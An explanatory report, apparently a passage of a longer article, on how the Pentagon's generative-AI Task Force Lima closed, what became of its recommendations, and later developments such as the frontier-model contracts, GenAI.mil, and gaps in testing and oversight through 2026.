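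Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. The department counted 378 AI use cases that month, or 126 for each person in the division. The division does not have to inspect each one, because the components have their own staff for that, but having only three people limits the help it can give.

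The GAO also found that the Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report at length. Hicks's memo had assigned the task force's lessons to this council, which stopped meeting at about the time the task force delivered its final findings. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components told the GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. After meetings resumed, the council still had no charter specifying how often it should meet.

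The rules may not have reached every project. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials admitted AI projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The Marine Corps told the GAO that the responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that companies revealed too little about their models. The GAO surveyed only one project in each of ten components, which is too few to tell how common these problems are.

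The GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, but Bot Mutiny quotes the GAO's finding that the CDAO was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during a reorganisation that followed its August 2025 move under the research and engineering office. Earlier GAO recommendations on the department's AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and the GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

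## The final report, the closure and what became of the advice

Task Force Lima ended by giving the Pentagon's leadership a detailed report, which the department has not published. AFCEA's *DoD Folds Task Force Lima Into a More Permanent AI Cell* reports that Plumb released only the executive summary on 11 December 2024 and closed the task force the same day. The four-page summary contains no test results or cost figures, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence behind the task force's conclusions.

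### Four findings

The task force found widespread opportunities to use generative AI in operations and administration. But units had to experiment to learn which uses worked, and their early trials were already running into technical and policy problems, especially when units tried to expand them.

The task force also found that the models hallucinated, had security weaknesses and could not reliably explain their answers, and that testers had few good techniques for assessing them. It expected the technology to improve quickly but never to become perfect, and wanted leaders to use it only where it was well suited to the job.

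The department was also short of skilled people. Many trials depended on "visionary leaders" with deep technical knowledge who could work with software companies. Officers usually change posts every few years, so a trial that depends on one of them may end when that officer moves. Even the most advanced trials lacked enough computing power.

Finally, the department bought and approved software too slowly. Its purchasing rules suit hardware such as ships, whose designs can change little for years. A company may replace an AI model while the department is still buying it, and the new version then needs testing again. New cybersecurity problems were also appearing faster than officials could update the process for approving software on military networks.

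Lugo and Martell had said much of this in public by spring 2024. The emphasis had changed since 2023, when the main worry was whether people could trust the models. Two of the four findings were about the department's own shortages and procedures.

### Who inherited the work

The task force made three recommendations. The department should keep running trials, with test teams attached and licences for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. It should rely on commercial products, and pay for its own research only where those products could not do a military task. It should also help the best trials expand by simplifying policies, teaching more people about AI and obtaining the necessary computing power.

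The CDAO then recommended closing the task force and splitting the remaining work into eight tasks, which it would lead with help from other offices.

| Remaining work | Offices supporting the CDAO |
|---|---|
| Places to experiment, exercises and pilots | Defense Innovation Unit; combatant commands |
| Following new models and testing techniques | Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Security standards shared across government | Chief Information Officer; Acquisition and Sustainment; Policy; Intelligence and Security |
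| Classification problems and secured chatbots | Chief Information Officer; Intelligence and Security |
| A strategy for buying and maintaining generative AI | Defense Innovation Unit; Chief Information Officer |
| Guidelines and policies | Policy |
| Faster security approvals | Chief Information Officer |
| Sharing knowledge and encouraging low-risk experiments | Military departments |

Putting the CDAO in charge of everything made it clear whom to hold responsible, but it also made the advice depend heavily on that office's staffing and priorities. The summary set no deadlines, and Oliverio reported that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was still mostly unstaffed in early 2026.

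### Why it closed early

Hicks had given the task force until February 2025. Plumb said that within 12 months it had produced recommendations concrete enough that the CDAO decided to start carrying them out. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) inferred that the task force had submitted its recommendations in August and that the CDAO had spent four months preparing a successor. The public summary must be later than August, because it cites a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October.

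Plumb also had a political reason to hurry. A February report would have reached a new administration after Plumb and Biden's other appointees had left. There is no evidence that this decided the date, but closing early did let Plumb launch and fund the successor before leaving.

Some of the task force's leaders joined the new body and others moved to different CDAO projects. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, Lugo promised that the task force's knowledge would carry over, saying, "It's not like we went ahead and burned all the documents." By then the task force's network had more than 800 members. Lugo's biggest lesson was that people had to stay involved in any work they gave to generative AI.

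### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

The successor was the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell (AI RCC), which the CDAO ran with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Its job was to try out products, judge whether they worked and whether people used them, and then buy the successful ones for wider use. Plumb said the task force had examined hundreds of tasks and sorted them into 15 areas, which became the cell's priorities:

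- **Warfighting (eight):** command and control, including decision support; operational planning; logistics; weapons development and testing; uncrewed and autonomous systems; intelligence; information operations; cyber operations.
- **Enterprise management (seven):** finance; human resources; supply chains; health care information; legal work; procurement; software development and cybersecurity.

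These areas cover most of what the department does, so they gave the cell little help in choosing where to start. The budget was more specific. Plumb announced $100 million from research funds for fiscal years 2024 and 2025:

- $40 million for small and non-traditional companies, with about 400 applications already in and awards due in mid-January 2025;
- $35 million for four pilots of frontier models, two in warfighting and two in enterprise management;
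- $20 million for computing power and four sandboxes, one each with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle;
- $5 million for experiments with users, through the GIDE series.

The four pilots were to start immediately and run in 90-day increments, according to Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*. On that schedule, the first results would have been ready in spring 2025, but none are public, so it is impossible to tell whether any of the pilots led to a product in wider use.

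It is also unclear whether the cell still operates. Its acting director, Jonathan Elliott, spoke about its purpose at a conference on 4 June 2025, MeriTalk reported. In July 2026 the CDAO website still described the cell in the present tense, on a page updated to use the name "Department of War". But the page listed no recent achievements and still invited readers to "stay tuned" for more company competitions.

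In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said its programmes would continue "uninterrupted". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website listed only Stanley and a deputy, and that Pentagon spokespersons did not provide a current organisational structure. The department has not publicly announced the cell's closure, but the cell has shown little sign of activity since mid-2025. Most of the visible work on generative AI now happens elsewhere in the office.

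### Licences for frontier models

The department followed the advice to license frontier models most clearly in summer 2025, when the CDAO awarded contracts to OpenAI in June and to Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. Each contract allowed the department to spend up to $200 million but did not commit it to that amount. OpenAI's agreement initially committed only $1.9 million, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

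The contracts also went beyond the task force's published advice, because they were for developing "agentic" AI, which the public summary does not discuss. Agentic systems can carry out a series of actions as well as produce text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of a system that books a holiday instead of only suggesting an itinerary. A mistaken action can be harder to catch than a mistake in a draft.

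Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, disputed the preference for commercial products. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf argued that commercial models are a much greater safety and security threat than models built for military purposes, and that the department had not properly assessed them. The task force argued that the department should buy commercial models because companies already had the talent and were improving the models quickly. Both points can be true, in which case good testing matters more.

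Three of the four suppliers now have models on GenAI.mil. Google's Gemini was available at the launch in December 2025. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, which Starshield AI now sells to the department, went live on 31 August 2026. Some earlier accounts had listed Grok as part of the platform.

Anthropic's Claude was also due to join, but the company and the Pentagon disagreed over the contract. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from national security systems.

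The courts have disagreed about whether that was legal. In August, a federal district judge ruled that the Pentagon's actions were "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in a separate case. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a security risk covered by the law (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

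Decisions by later leaders caused this dispute, and the task force's public advice did not settle who should set the limits on a licensed model. Under the same leaders, the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers authorised on its most highly classified networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

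### From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil

The task force had recommended that the department expand two secured chatbots, the Air Force Research Laboratory's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. The laboratory had launched NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. It attracted 80,000 users in three months and eventually reached 700,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The task force had asked for security approvals that the whole department would accept. But in April 2025, four months after the task force closed, the Army blocked the Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, from its networks, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data.

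The department ended this dispute by replacing the experimental chatbots with a single platform. It shut down NIPRGPT in December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, which all the armed services have since adopted as their preferred system. GenAI.mil provided the secured alternative to public tools that the task force wanted, although the task force had recommended expanding the in-house platforms.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who has overseen the CDAO since August 2025, justified the change of direction by pointing to the companies' progress. In remarks published by George Washington University, he said four companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars and that people had become more familiar with AI and less afraid of it. GenAI.mil fits the task force's preference for commercial products, but Michael and his colleagues decided to build it and make it the only approved platform.

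Use has grown quickly. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave the platform's total at the start of July 2026. On 22 September James Mazol, Michael's deputy, still put the total at 1.7 million, out of about 3 million personnel, and estimated that half a million used generative AI almost every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that higher figure from another senior official. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the platform's total, so Mazol was probably repeating the July figure.

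Mazol contrasted the 1.7 million with "roughly 80,000" users of generative AI when the Trump administration took office in January 2025. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, since NIPRGPT alone had reached 80,000 users by about September 2024. These figures don't measure whether people work better or faster with the tools, or how often they catch mistakes.

The CDAO has also created a new team, the GenAI.mil Task Force, to help units use the platform. Two captains lead the team, which sends technical experts to units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). This partly addresses the shortage of skilled people that Task Force Lima found. However, the new team's mission is to speed up the use of generative AI, while Lima had to work out whether and where it was suitable.

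### Computing power

The advice on computing has produced fewer visible results. Plumb said in December 2024 that two of the four sandboxes would open in mid-January and the other two by summer, but no public evidence confirms that they opened. The department has obtained enough capacity to run a chatbot for a large workforce, but it is still short of computing power.

In September 2026, Stanley said, "We don't have the capacity" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He called this an industry-wide problem and wanted the department to cut running costs by choosing models of the right size for each job. The task force had also wanted to match models to tasks, though mainly to make sure the models were good enough. Demand will probably rise further, because the department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

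### Testing

The department has done some useful testing since the task force closed. In one set of trials, testers looked for flaws in LLMs for military health care and found more than 800 potential problems, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests 1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions*. The task force wanted this kind of work, but the trials covered only one field, and there is no public evidence that test teams now routinely accompany pilot projects.

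Later leaders have prioritized speed. The department's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. Kane and Chaudhry trace the strategy to an executive order of April 2025 and the White House's AI Action Plan of that July. The task force had also complained about slow procedures, but it wanted more testing alongside faster adoption, so the 30-day rule is better understood as the new administration's own policy.

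Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers but argue that the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for reliable and controllable AI but did not name an office to ensure it or fund the work. Task Force Lima had at least named the responsible offices. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for initial demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects. GenAI.mil, one of those projects, plainly works as a service, so the missed deadline indicates a lack of public evidence more than a failure of the technology.

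The stakes are higher than in 2024, when the task force favoured using generative AI for forms and summaries. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Streilein had wanted much higher confidence for firing weapons than for planning, but the department has not published evidence of the performance it required before using a model for targeting.

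### Faster approvals

The task force wanted faster decisions on whether software could run on military networks, possibly prepared with help from generative AI. No public figures compare approval times before and after its advice. In one case with known dates, the department announced on 9 February 2026 that it was adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, and staff gained access on 31 August, almost seven months later. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the launch followed months of security testing.

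That is a long wait compared with the 30-day target, but connecting a new supplier for the first time should take longer than updating a model already on the platform. The next few updates to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok will be a better test of that target.

Two newer measures deal with related problems. The chief information officer's procedures for developing software with AI took effect in September 2026 (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). In October the department began a pilot that uses AI to manage classification (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). Its stated aim is to fix outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information. The pilot might eventually help with classification by aggregation, but the department has not announced a solution to that problem.
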